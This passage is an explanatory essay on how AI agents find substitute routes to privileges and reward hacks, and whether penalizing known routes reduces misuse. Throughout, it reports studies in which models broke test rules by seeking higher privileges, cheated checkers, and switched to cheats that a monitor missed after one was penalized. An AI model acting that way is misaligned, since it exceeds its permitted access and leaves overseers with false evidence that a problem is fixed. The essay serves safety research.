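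The estimate can also be too high. If one team looks only at file permissions and the other only at leaked credentials, their lists may have nothing in common even if each team finds every route of its kind. The uncorrected formula then gives no finite answer, and the corrected one can be far too high. Two copies of the same AI model probably find the same routes easy to spot, so their lists would overlap too much and the estimate would be too low.

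Two programs' results can overlap closely even when both programs miss the same routes, as the comparison of ChainReactor and APEX shows. Of the 50 machines that both programs searched, ChainReactor found chains on two, and APEX found chains on those two and four others. Both versions of the formula estimate that exactly six machines have chains, which would mean that APEX missed none. But both programs use the same planner and take their information about what ordinary tools can do from GTFOBins. Neither can find a route through an undiscovered kernel flaw, so such a route can't affect the overlap, and more searches with the same two programs wouldn't reveal it.

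## How many routes AI agents find

ChainReactor and APEX are limited to a fixed list of step types, but an agent built on a language model can take other steps, such as reading a note in somebody's home folder, guessing that one of the words is a password and trying it. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (Normann, Happe and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 12 Linux machines, each with one deliberate weakness. With half an hour for each machine, ChainReactor found a plan for one. The language model Claude Opus 4.7 became root in all ten runs on every machine.

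This test measures whether an agent finds a route that the builders of those machines planted. Two other things matter more for penalties: how many distinct routes to the same goal an agent finds over repeated attempts, and whether it finds routes that nobody knew about. Researchers have measured these less often, partly because a test with a known answer is easier to build and score.

### One planted weakness per machine

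The 12 machines come from an early study of the subject, *LLMs as Hackers* (Happe, Kaplan and Cito, 2023). Each machine had a single weakness, such as a careless sudo rule or a root password in the command history. GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the strongest models, became root on 33% to 83% of the machines, depending on how much help it had. A professional tester did so on 75%, and the open model Llama3 on at most 33%.

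Normann and colleagues wanted a model that could run on one consumer graphics card, so they started with one that had 4 billion parameters. They trained it on machines that a program generated from ten families of weakness. The program varied the usernames, passwords and file locations, and left out the values used on the 12 test machines, so the model could not pass by memorizing answers. They first trained the model to imitate successful runs by a larger model, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for becoming root and −1 for failing, plus a small bonus for quick successes.

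Each test run could last up to 60 rounds, each consisting of one response from the model and the commands it issues. The main comparison counts successes within 20 rounds. The original small model succeeded in 40.8% of 120 runs, the same model after imitation training in 79.2%, and the fully trained version in 93.3%. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 100%. Within five rounds, the fully trained small model succeeded more often than Claude Opus 4.7, at 78.3% compared with 66.7%.

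All eight of the model's failures were on the machine where its account belonged to the Docker group. This was the only family of weakness that Normann and colleagues had kept out of training. In every failed run the model noticed that it could use Docker, and it usually became root inside a container, but it got no further before the run ended. So it had learned to find new examples of familiar kinds of route, rather than to find routes of every kind. When Normann and colleagues tried adding a bonus to the reward for using fewer rounds, the models often attempted familiar exploits before they had seen any evidence for them, and success on unfamiliar generated machines fell from 90% to 75% as training went on.

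These percentages don't count substitutes, because a run ends as soon as the agent is root. An agent that knows one way to get root on each machine scores the same 100% as an agent that knows ten. Every machine also had a weakness, so the test doesn't show what an agent does on a machine without one, where it should stop and report.

### Why small models miss routes

In *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents*, Probst, Happe and Cito (2026) used the same test to study why small models fail. They gave models from 2024 two kinds of help. One was a short hint about which part of the system to examine. The other was a set of five aids: reasoning step by step, looking up reference material, following a checklist, shortening the record of earlier commands, and analyzing each output before acting again. The table gives the share of machines that each model solved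 in at least one of three runs.

| Model | No help | Hints | Aids | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8% | 8% | 17% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8% | 25% | 42% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17% | 33% | 25% | 83% |

For the two smallest models, hints alone or aids alone added at most one machine, but the two together added seven. The models learned from the hints where to look for a weakness and from the aids how to act on it. Probst and colleagues conclude that small models are still limited by their ability to find the weakness, rather than their ability to exploit it.

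The models failed partly because they didn't recognize usable routes. On one machine, every model listed the program that could have given it root access, then focused on others that could not. Without hints, no model solved any of the three machines with leaked passwords or keys in the "information disclosure" group. Claude Opus 4.7 later solved all three without hints, so this weakness is specific to models of a certain size and date.

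### Longer planted routes

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tests models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In May 2026, a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete another range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

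*RangeFactory* (2026) builds such ranges automatically. It produced 1,148 of them from 287 distinct attack chains, keeping a range only if software had carried out its whole chain. The agents it tested were much better at breaking into the first machines than at continuing from there. A network can therefore contain a long route that a particular agent can't use as a substitute, at least until a better model replaces that agent.

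### Several routes to the same goal

A test that counts distinct routes has to stop accepting a solution once an agent has used it. *Beyond One Path* (Park, Baek and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test outside computer security, in which agents play text games similar to escape rooms. Each game goal, such as getting rid of a beehive, has four planned solutions that work by different mechanisms. An agent gets four attempts, and the game blocks each solution that succeeds.

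Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of eight models, found 30 of the 56 solutions, or about two per goal. GPT-5.4 found 27, and the two weakest models found seven each. People found about 45 on average. When the game blocked a solution, the models tended to try another tool within the same mechanism instead of switching mechanisms. An agent that does this would find close substitutes, such as using a stack set instead of a stack, more readily than distant ones.

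The habit may depend partly on how the agent is set up to search. Park and colleagues also had agents propose actions without seeing the goal or their earlier failures, then choose among the proposals with both in view. All four models they tested this way found more solutions. Stronger models have appeared since, so the figure of two in four suggests a pattern but may not be accurate for current agents.

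*TerminalWorld* (2026) provides indirect evidence from ordinary computer work. Its tasks come from recordings of people using a terminal, and it scores only the final state, so agents may get there however they like. For each solved task, it compares the agent's commands with the person's:

overlap = |A ∩ H| / |A ∪ H|

where A is the set of commands the agent used and H is the set the person used. The median overlap was 21.4%, so agents usually reached the same result with mostly different commands.

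However, different commands can follow the same route. In one task, a person prepared access to a disk image by hand, while agents used standard tools. They had no commands in common, but an administrator could have stopped both by removing access to the disk image. Counting command sequences would therefore greatly overstate the number of independent routes. The count would still matter to anyone planning to penalize particular commands, because agents could take the same route with other commands.

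### Routes that nobody planted

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) provides the strongest evidence on unplanned routes. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in every completed run, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. Antipov (2026), in *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 attempts, and that its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so these results show what the models can do, but the public versions may behave differently.

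The network had at least one route, even though its designers hadn't put any there. If AISI had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, it might have concluded that the network had none. But a success rate doesn't show how many routes there are, because 12 successes could have used 12 different routes or all the same one.

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which AISI tested AI agents on a staging version of its own research platform, which runs on AWS. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and found several previously unknown problems, including routes to higher privileges. One route combined five steps and led to other users' work and data. AISI's engineers could follow it once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150, and AISI has since closed it.

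An autonomous agent and a security researcher working with a model each found the weakness behind this route. As in the capture-recapture examples, this overlap could mean that few such routes remain, or only that this one was easy to find.

AISI also had a model read the platform's source code. This produced the most reports rated high or critical, but an experienced engineer judged many of them less serious than the model had, or impossible to exploit. A model can therefore report many more routes than it has actually found, which is why the AI-assisted search for new AWS routes included automated tests.

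### What more attempts add

Suppose an agent has a discovery probability of pᵢ for route i. If its attempts are independent, the expected number of distinct routes it finds in n attempts is

E(n) = Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

Suppose the discovery probabilities on the build server are 50% for the colleague's password, 20% for the archiver, 5% for the cleanup script and 1% for a container. The table gives the chance that the agent has found each route after a given number of attempts.

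| Attempts | Password | Archiver | Script | Container | Expected number found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% | 5% | 1% | 0.8 |
| 10 | >99% | 89% | 40% | 10% | 2.4 |
| 100 | >99% | >99% | 99% | 63% | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | >99% | >99% | >99% | >99% | 4.0 |

Someone testing the agent on the same server would probably see at most one route after one run and three or four after a hundred.

Longer attempts have a similar effect. On Normann and colleagues' 12 machines, the model DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded in 52.5% of runs within 20 rounds and 92.5% within 60. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* measures effort in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. When AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt, models solved an additional 8% or so of the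 tasks. An average run at the larger budget still cost only about $10.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for ten models on 71 security puzzles, all with the same limit of 50 million tokens. All ten models were still improving at that limit, so an agent that fails with a smaller budget may simply have run out of tokens.

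McFadyen and colleagues also distinguish reach, the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two of five attempts, from reliability, which is how often it solves the tasks within its reach. Newer models improved on both in the security puzzles. Requiring two successes excludes lucky ones, which is sensible when measuring skill. It is less suitable for predicting what training will reinforce. A route with a discovery probability of 10% has only an 8% chance of appearing at least twice in five attempts:

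1 − 0.9⁵ − 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.08

The model that Normann and colleagues selected had trained for 300 steps of 80 attempts each, or 24,000 in total. If a route were available in every attempt and the agent had a 10% chance of finding it each time, the agent would find it about 2,400 times. A five-attempt test would usually not credit the agent with that route, even though training would reinforce it repeatedly.

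The formula also assumes that finding one route does not stop the agent from finding another, but an agent usually stops looking once it has the access it needs. If it always checks the logs first and the password is always there, a thousand attempts will reveal only one route. It may find the others only after the password stops working or stops earning a reward. This is why Park and colleagues' game blocks each solution after an agent has used it, and why an agent's past behavior on an unchanged server can undercount its substitutes.

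### Memory and sharing

Separate attempts often find the same routes. If a server has four routes and each attempt finds one of them, with all four equally likely, an agent needs 4 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4), or about 8.3, attempts on average to find them all. If the agent records the routes it finds and looks only for new ones, it needs four attempts, provided each one still succeeds.

Memory also helps within an attempt. Happe and colleagues doubled GPT-4-Turbo's success rate without hints, from 33% to 66%, by having the model reflect on what it had learned and keep the result. In Probst and colleagues' tests with hints, shortening the record of earlier commands alone raised Llama 3.1 8B's success rate from 17% to 50%. But in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), compressing an agent's history removed credentials and network information, and the agent went back to machines it had already examined.

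Agents that share what they find can also combine partial discoveries. Suppose a route has five steps and an agent has a 50% chance of discovering each one. A single agent discovers all five with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If ten agents work separately, the chance that at least one of them has the whole route is about 27%. If they pool their discoveries, they need only one agent to have found each step, and their chance is

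(1 − 0.5¹⁰)⁵ ≈ 99.5%

This overstates the benefit for most real routes, because an agent often can't see a later step until it has completed the earlier ones. It applies best to separate pieces of information, such as a password in one place and the matching account name in another.

Direct evidence on agents sharing their discoveries is limited. *Thinking in Graphs* (dos Santos, 2026) proposes that agents record their discoveries in a common attack graph and search it for complete routes. The demonstration is a single run on an artificial network, so it shows that the design works but not how much it helps. The paper also cites earlier research in which teams of agents exploited real flaws that single agents could not.

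Reinforcement learning has a similar effect even if the agents never communicate, because every attempt updates the same parameters.

### Finding a route and using it

On the Linux machines and the cyber ranges, the agents' task was to gain access, so the results measure their ability to do so. A coding agent repairing a build may decide not to use a route it has found, or may not realize the route would help.

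*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) placed ready-made solutions where agents would probably see them during ordinary tasks. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents came across the solution in about 80% of runs but used it in 37% to 50%. In AppWorld, where agents work with simulated apps, they came across it in more than 90% of runs and used it in at most 6.3%. The study attributes the gap to agents failing to consider what they had seen. If so, the low rates of use are not evidence of restraint, and a more attentive model might use the solutions more often.

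AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* comes closer to measuring willingness. Five models had to solve security tasks under rules that limited what they could attack. All five sometimes tried to break these rules without being prompted, for instance by seeking higher privileges on systems outside the test. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates for 475 runs per model, including 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The true rates may be higher, because AISI's monitor can miss cases.

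Models often tried several prohibited methods across the tests, sometimes more than one in a single run. More capable models were not consistently more or less likely to break the rules. AISI therefore thinks that the details of a model's training have a large influence on this behavior, alongside its capability.

The chance that an agent uses a particular route in one attempt is

u = p × w

where p is the discovery probability and w is the chance that the agent uses the route once it has found it. An agent that finds a substitute in 80% of attempts and uses it one time in ten has a rate of 8%. So does an agent that finds it in 10% of attempts and uses it eight times in ten. A test that records only use can't tell these agents apart. But if both became capable enough to find the substitute every time, with no change in willingness, the more restrained agent would use it in 10% of attempts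 and the other in 80%.

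## What a penalty achieves when substitutes remain

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how much a penalty achieves when the list leaves some routes out. It separates several effects that are hard to tell apart on a real system.

Suppose a system has N routes to the same privilege and developers penalize m of them. In one attempt at a task, the agent finds each route with discovery probability p. The model assumes that finding one route makes the agent neither more nor less likely to find another, that the routes don't change, and that the agent searches widely instead of settling on one idea. It also assumes, for now, that the agent never uses a listed route and is as willing as ever to use the rest. The chance that it finds at least one unpenalized route in one attempt is

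1 − (1 − p)^(N − m)

The table uses N = 40 and p = 0.05.

| Routes penalized | Chance of finding an unpenalized route |
|---|---|
| 0 | 87% |
| 10 | 79% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 30 | 40% |
| 40 | 0% |

The first ten entries lower the chance by less than 9 percentage points, because an attempt that would have turned up one of those routes often turns up another. The last ten lower it by 40 points. So developers who see little improvement from a short list can't conclude that a complete list would fail.

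### Easy routes and hard ones

Real routes differ in difficulty, and this can reverse the lesson. Suppose five of the 40 routes are easy to find, with p = 0.3, and the other 35 are hard, with p = 0.005. With no penalties, the agent finds at least one route in 86% of attempts:

1 − 0.7⁵ × 0.995³⁵ ≈ 0.86

That is almost the same as before, but penalizing the five easy routes now lowers the chance to 16%. Penalizing five of the hard ones would leave it at about 86%. Penalizing five well-chosen routes can therefore lower the chance far more than penalizing ten did when all routes were equally easy, even though it leaves more routes open.

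Developers may not need to know in advance which routes are easy. An agent that is willing to use any route will use the easy ones most often, so those appear first in the training records. The records can still miss many routes. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a language model whose developers had an agent search their training environments for ways to cheat. The agent found many that the developers had not seen during training and that their existing cleanup did not cover.

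### What a thousand attempts change

An agent that finds an unpenalized route in 16% of attempts takes about six attempts, on average, to find its first one. For an agent that does a single task and no longer learns, 16% is a large improvement on 86%. In training, six attempts are almost nothing. Over 1,000 attempts, the chance that the agent finds a particular hard route at least once is

1 − 0.995^1000 ≈ 99%

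On average, the agent would find 34.8 of the 35 routes, and the scoring procedure may reward each of them. Without any penalties, the first discovery would have taken 1.2 attempts on average, so the penalty delayed it by about five attempts.

A rare behavior still has to spread after the agent discovers it. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments on reward hacking, or earning reward without doing the intended task. In one, a small language model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and the scoring secretly favored stories that contained a particular word, with a different word in each training run.

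| Rewarded word | Share of stories with it at the start | Training steps until half had it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

Each step used 128 stories, so "Tuesday" would have appeared about once every five steps at first. By step 100, it was in 47.7% of the stories. It started out about 50 times rarer than "forgotten" and took at least nine times as long to spread, so rarity delayed the behavior but didn't prevent it. However, putting a word in a story takes no skill, while a given agent may be unable to carry out a chain through three cloud roles. In that case, the chain's discovery probability is zero however long training lasts.

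Some flaws also go unused for a whole training run. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had a language model score answers and gave it a known bias, such as a preference for answers that praise themselves. The model in training began to exploit the bias between steps 68 and 478 in six of eight runs, and never did in the other two. It tended to start earlier when the favored behavior often accompanied good answers, perhaps because training reinforced the two together. If the same holds for computer access, the agent would discover the route through the build server's archiver early, since it already unpacks archives as part of its job.

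In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs on coding tasks and recorded when hacks reached at least half of a model's attempts. Sampling more attempts per task could make this happen sooner, presumably because rare hacks were then more likely to appear and earn reward. But a model that hacked more often at the start could still take longer to reach the halfway point, and the timing differed between runs with identical settings. The 99% figure therefore estimates discovery and is of little use for predicting how soon a discovered hack will dominate.

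It also depends on p staying constant. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens answers that a model already tends to give, and can make unlikely correct answers less likely. In the same way, an agent could become less likely to try a hard route before it finds it. If p starts at 0.005 and falls by 1% with each attempt, the chance of finding the route in 1,000 attempts is only 39%. Developers usually try to avoid this narrowing because they lose good solutions too. *BroRL* (2025), for example, proposes broader exploration during training, which would tend to find rare routes as well.

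### Where the probability goes

So far the penalty has only removed routes from the agent's options. In practice the agent has to do something else instead, and that need not be another route. Suppose that when the coding agent meets the protected directory, it uses the colleague's password 60% of the time, reports the problem 30%, uses the archiver 8% and edits the cleanup script 2%. If a penalty eliminates use of the password and the other options keep their relative sizes, each option's probability q becomes

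q′ = q / (1 − 0.6)

Reporting rises to 75%, the archiver to 20% and the script to 5%. The two substitutes together rise from 10% to 25%, but most of the password's former share goes to honest reports.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) examines this mechanism for individual tokens. Zhu, Xia and colleagues trained two models on mathematics by penalizing wrong answers without rewarding right ones, and both models improved. A penalty lowers the internal score of the token the model chose and raises the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability. The model turns scores into probabilities with an exponential function, so a larger increase in score multiplies a token's probability by a larger factor. The most likely alternative therefore gains more than a proportional share, an effect that *Beyond the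 Sampled Token* (2025) also describes. If whole courses of action behave like tokens, the agent in the example would end up reporting more than 75% of the time.

A penalty alone would then have achieved most of what its designers wanted, but ordinary training also rewards success. If a repaired build earns 1 and a report earns nothing, each successful use of the archiver makes the agent more likely to use it again, and the archiver's 20% share grows at the expense of reporting. The agent's habits determine which option it chooses immediately after the penalty, but the rewards for the remaining options matter more over a long run.

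### Whether avoidance spreads to unlisted routes

An agent may also learn to avoid routes that resemble the listed ones. Take the 40 equally easy routes again, with ten penalized, and suppose the agent avoids each of the other 30 with probability 0.9. If these are separate matters, so that avoiding one route says nothing about the next, the chance that it finds and uses a substitute in one attempt falls from 79% to 14%:

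1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.1)³⁰ ≈ 0.14

If the agent instead has a 0.9 probability of learning one general rule that leads it to avoid all 30, the chance is 0.1 × 79%, or about 8%.

These two results diverge over a long training run. Suppose the agent's attitude to each route is fixed from the start and it eventually finds every route. If its attitudes are separate, it needs only one exception among the 30, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%, whereas under a general rule the chance stays at 10%.

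| Chance of avoiding an unlisted route | One attempt, separate attitudes | One attempt, general rule | Long training, separate attitudes | Long training, general rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 45% | 31% | >99% | 40% |
| 80% | 26% | 16% | >99% | 20% |
| 90% | 14% | 8% | 96% | 10% |
| 99% | 1.5% | 0.8% | 26% | 1% |

Testing single attempts can therefore miss the difference that matters most in training. An agent that has a 99% chance of avoiding each route is more likely to end up with a usable substitute than an agent that has an 80% chance of having learned the general rule.

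Experiments suggest that avoidance spreads, but incompletely. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models a number puzzle in which they could cheat by changing the problem or the program that checked the answer. After one model had learned to cheat, they penalized both kinds of tampering and then tested the model on two sets of ordinary coding problems, where cheating usually meant copying the expected answers into the code. As the penalty increased, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 38% to 15% on one set and from 14% to 3% on the other. These are reductions of 61% and 79%, so the first two rows of the table are probably more realistic than the last two.

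Avoidance also seems to spread further between similar behaviors. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) tested whether a remedy for one kind of reward hacking also reduced others. A remedy for needlessly long answers reduced sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from 72.4% to 42.1%. A remedy for sycophancy had a smaller effect on cheating on code, reducing it from 61.3% to 48.2%. By analogy, a penalty for creating a cloud stack with a powerful role might well also discourage the agent from using stack sets, which are nearly the same, but it would be less likely to discourage the agent from starting a container.

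How far avoidance spreads may also differ between models. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. A tendency to cheat spread much more readily across problems in the GPT-OSS family of models than in the Qwen 3 family. Avoidance may not follow the same pattern as cheating, but this difference is a reason to measure generalization separately for each model.

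Avoidance also may not last. In *SimHack*, rewarding a hack on one task could make hacks more likely on others, so a single rewarded substitute might weaken a general rule. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that hacks that training had suppressed became common again within 22 steps once they earned reward, compared with 164 steps the first time.

### How much worse the next route is

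An agent that finds a substitute may still have little reason to use it. Let a route's value be the average reward from trying it, including the attempts that fail. If the values of N routes fall uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the expected gap between the best and the second best is

1 / (N + 1)

The N values divide the interval from 0 to 1 into N + 1 pieces of equal average length, and one of these pieces is the gap between the two highest values. This gap averages 0.2 with four routes and about 0.024 with 40, so the more routes there are, the less an agent loses by switching from the best to the second best.

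This result depends on the values having a ceiling. Suppose they instead follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, in which most values are small and a few are very large. The expected gap between the best and the second best is then 1 for any number of routes. This is because the exponential distribution is memoryless, meaning that if a value exceeds some level, the expected excess is 1 whatever the level.

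| Routes | Uniform: best | Uniform: second | Exponential: best | Exponential: second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 2.08 | 1.08 |
| 40 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 4.28 | 3.28 |
| 400 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 6.57 | 5.57 |

With 40 routes, losing the best one reduces the agent's reward by about 2% in the uniform case and 23% in the exponential one. Penalizing more routes widens the difference. If developers penalize the ten best of the 40 routes, the best remaining value is 0.73 in the uniform case and 1.35 in the exponential one. If they penalize ten at random, it is 0.97 in the uniform case and 4.0 in the exponential one.

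The uniform case is closer to the build server, where a repaired build earns 1 however the agent obtained access, so two reliable routes have almost the same value. The exponential case better fits tasks with open-ended scores, such as making a program run as fast as possible, where one exploit may be far better than all the others. Arbital gives a human example of near substitutes in which, after a law forbids a profitable practice, people often adopt a very similar one that barely complies.

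An agent can compare only the routes it has found. With 40 routes and p = 0.05, it finds two per attempt on average. If it has found exactly two, the expected gap between them in the uniform case is 1/3, compared with 1/41 between the best two if it had found all 40. Having many routes therefore makes the loss from switching small only once the agent has had enough attempts to find them.

### When switching pays

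The alternatives to a substitute are honest work and an honest report. Let v be the value of the best unpenalized route the agent has found, h the average reward for trying to do the task with the access it has, and r the reward for reporting that it can't. Switching to the substitute pays when

v > max(h, r)

The penalty does not appear in this condition. It matters only for whether the agent gives up the listed route. If that route was worth v₁ before the penalty, the scoring procedure detects it with probability d, and the penalty has size λ, the agent does better elsewhere when

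v₁ − dλ < max(v, h, r)

Suppose the colleague's password is worth 0.98, the archiver 0.95 and a report 0.6, and the agent can't repair the build honestly. If the scoring procedure always detects use of the password, any penalty above 0.03 makes the archiver the better choice. A penalty of 100 has the same result, because it doesn't change how the archiver compares with the report. But if the procedure detects the password only once in 100 attempts, the penalty has to exceed 3 before the archiver becomes the better choice.

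Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) report an experiment in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* in which penalizing one kind of cheating led a model to cheat in another way, and changing the size of the penalty made little difference. They deliberately chose settings where penalties have this effect, so the result shows that it can happen but doesn't indicate how often.

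Developers can also raise r. If the agent has found k substitutes with uniform values, the chance that none of them beats reporting is rᵏ. With r = 0.6, that is 60% for one substitute and 22% for three. With 30 substitutes, r would have to be about 0.98 for a 50% chance. But an agent that earned 0.98 for every report would do best to report at once unless it was almost certain it could repair the build. Developers could avoid this by rewarding a report only when the task can't be done with the agent's access, but they would have to know which tasks those are.

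The value of honest work varies with the task. On most days, the fault is in a file that the coding agent is allowed to change, so h is close to 1 and no substitute would earn the agent noticeably more. The agent gains from switching mainly on tasks it can't complete honestly. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), training environments that allow cheating, or that a model can solve only by cheating, contribute disproportionately to misbehavior. The company advises outside testers to confirm that each challenge is solvable, because agents often look for other ways to succeed when it isn't.

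Prime Intellect's experiments fit this, with one complication. In another set of runs, the model had to write a short text that met several explicit requirements, and the scoring secretly rewarded the word "silver". When a text had to meet every requirement to earn the ordinary reward, which the model's texts almost never did, the word spread to half of the texts in 38 steps. It took 58 and 77 steps in two versions where the model could improve gradually. But it also spread fairly quickly, in 47 and 51 steps, when the ordinary task was so easy that the model earned full marks from the start, because "silver" still added a bonus on top of honest work. A build server that gives a reward of 1 for any repaired build offers no such bonus, but one that also rewards speed might, if a shortcut through the archiver is quicker than an honest repair.

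Prime Intellect also tried forbidding the letter "v", so that no text containing "silver" could obey all the rules, but the word spread anyway. The new rule had made the honest task harder, so the model had less to gain from doing that task. A penalty list could have the same effect if it discouraged actions that the agent needs for ordinary repairs, because that would lower h as well as v₁.

### Shared discoveries and growing lists

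The assumption that the agent finds each route separately is often wrong, because routes share steps. Suppose the 30 unpenalized routes are passwords in one folder, which the agent opens in 5% of attempts. It finds 1.5 routes per attempt on average, the same as if it had a separate 5% chance of finding each password. But its chance of finding at least one is 5%, not 79%. Penalizing 29 of the passwords would still leave a 5% chance of finding an unpenalized one.

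Training can also lead an agent to search narrowly. In experiments by Khalifa and colleagues, almost all of one trained model's cheats changed the checking program, while all of another's changed the problem's target number.

The number of routes is not fixed either. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes simulated rule systems in which each loophole that models found led to a new rule. The models kept finding loopholes over 100 rounds, partly because many rules addressed an exploit's wording but not its mechanism. A penalty list can grow too. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) presents a method that adds penalties during training, but only for behavior that already appears in the model's output.

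In the model, the number of unpenalized routes falls only if the penalty list grows faster than the set of routes. Anthropic reports that by spring 2026, reward hacks and misconfigurations had begun to appear faster than it could filter or fix them. It stopped changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for various problems. Suppose a company's systems gain five routes a month and its developers add three to the penalty list. After a year, the number of unpenalized routes has risen from 30 to 54. With p = 0.05, the chance of finding one in a single attempt is then 94%, higher than the 87% before the developers had penalized anything.

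## What happens after a route is closed or penalized

The figures for the growing penalty list are invented, and we can learn how readily anyone switches routes only by observing it. Researchers have studied for decades what human offenders do after closures, and they have recently begun to count what trained models do. The effects of closing a route and of penalizing it need separate evidence, because a penalized route still works and what the agent does next depends on what it learned.

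### Human attackers and closed routes

For years, criminals emailed Office files containing malicious macros, which are small programs stored inside documents. In February 2022, Microsoft announced that Office would block macros by default in files from the internet. The email security company Proofpoint reported in *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) that attackers' use of macro attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Over the same months, their use of archives, disk images and shortcut files rose by nearly 175%. Much of the switch therefore happened before the block had reached most users.

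These percentages don't show whether the total number of campaigns changed, because each is relative to its own starting count. If there had been 100 campaigns of each kind at first, the total would have risen from 200 to 309. With 300 macro campaigns and 100 of the other kind, it would have fallen from 400 to 377.

Attackers also return to software after its makers have patched it. Maddie Stone, a security researcher at Google, counted 18 zero-day flaws that attackers exploited in the first half of 2022, and at least nine were variants of flaws that makers had already patched. For the whole year, Stone's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) counts 41 exploited flaws, of which 17 were variants of previously reported ones. This is Yudkowsky's nearest unblocked strategy in practice. Both counts include only exploited flaws and leave out patches that nobody got around, so they don't measure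 how often attackers get around a patch.

Criminologists call it displacement when blocking an opportunity for crime moves the crime to another place, time, target or method. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit. Of 574 observations in these evaluations, 26% showed displacement and 27% showed the opposite, diffusion of benefits, in which crime also fell in places or among targets that the measure did not cover. In the 13 studies with enough data for a comparison, displacement to nearby places tended to be smaller than the original reduction in crime. An earlier review of 55 studies (Hesseling, 1994) found no displacement in 22 of them and complete displacement in none.

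These studies probably miss some displacement, since a researcher who measures burglary in the next neighborhood will not notice a burglar who has switched to fraud. Burglars also probably switch less than software agents would. Many burglars act only when they see an easy opportunity, whereas an agent with a large token budget can keep looking, and trying another route uses very little of that budget. Professional attackers who send malicious email are probably a closer comparison, and they switched methods within months.

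### Reward hacks under a penalty

Ward and colleagues give the clearest count of a penalized hack and its possible substitutes, in the experiment where they found that the size of the penalty made little difference. A model with 8 billion parameters had to combine given numbers to reach a target number, using each once. It returned its answer and the program that checked the answer, so it could cheat in three ways: replace the check with one that always passes, delete the rule about using each number once, or swap in an easier problem. A monitor detected every case of the first kind and none of the other two.

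Before training, the model replaced the check in 2.0% of attempts, deleted the rule in 1.6% and swapped the problem in 0.8%. After training without a penalty, it replaced the check in most attempts. After training with a penalty for detected cheating, it no longer replaced the check, but it deleted the rule in about 26% of attempts, up from 1.6%, and the monitor detected no cheating.

The displacement was real but incomplete, since 26% is well below "most". The comparison is rough, because two of the three unpenalized runs collapsed and the model became worse at the puzzle. Developers who trusted the monitor would have wrongly thought the problem was gone and had no reason to look for the remaining hack.

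Ward and colleagues then gave the trained models ordinary coding problems from two collections, HumanEval and LeetCode, in a version that allowed cheating. The table shows the share of attempts in which the models cheated, with the study's smaller categories combined.

| Kind of cheating | HumanEval, no penalty | HumanEval, penalty | LeetCode, no penalty | LeetCode, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
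| Tests that always pass | 26.3% | 0.5% | 19.2% | 0.4% |
| Copying expected answers into the code | 2.7% | 3.0% | 31.2% | 28.8% |
| Other changes to the tests | 0.2% | 3.9% | 12.5% | 10.1% |
| Total | 29.2% | 7.4% | 62.9% | 39.3% |

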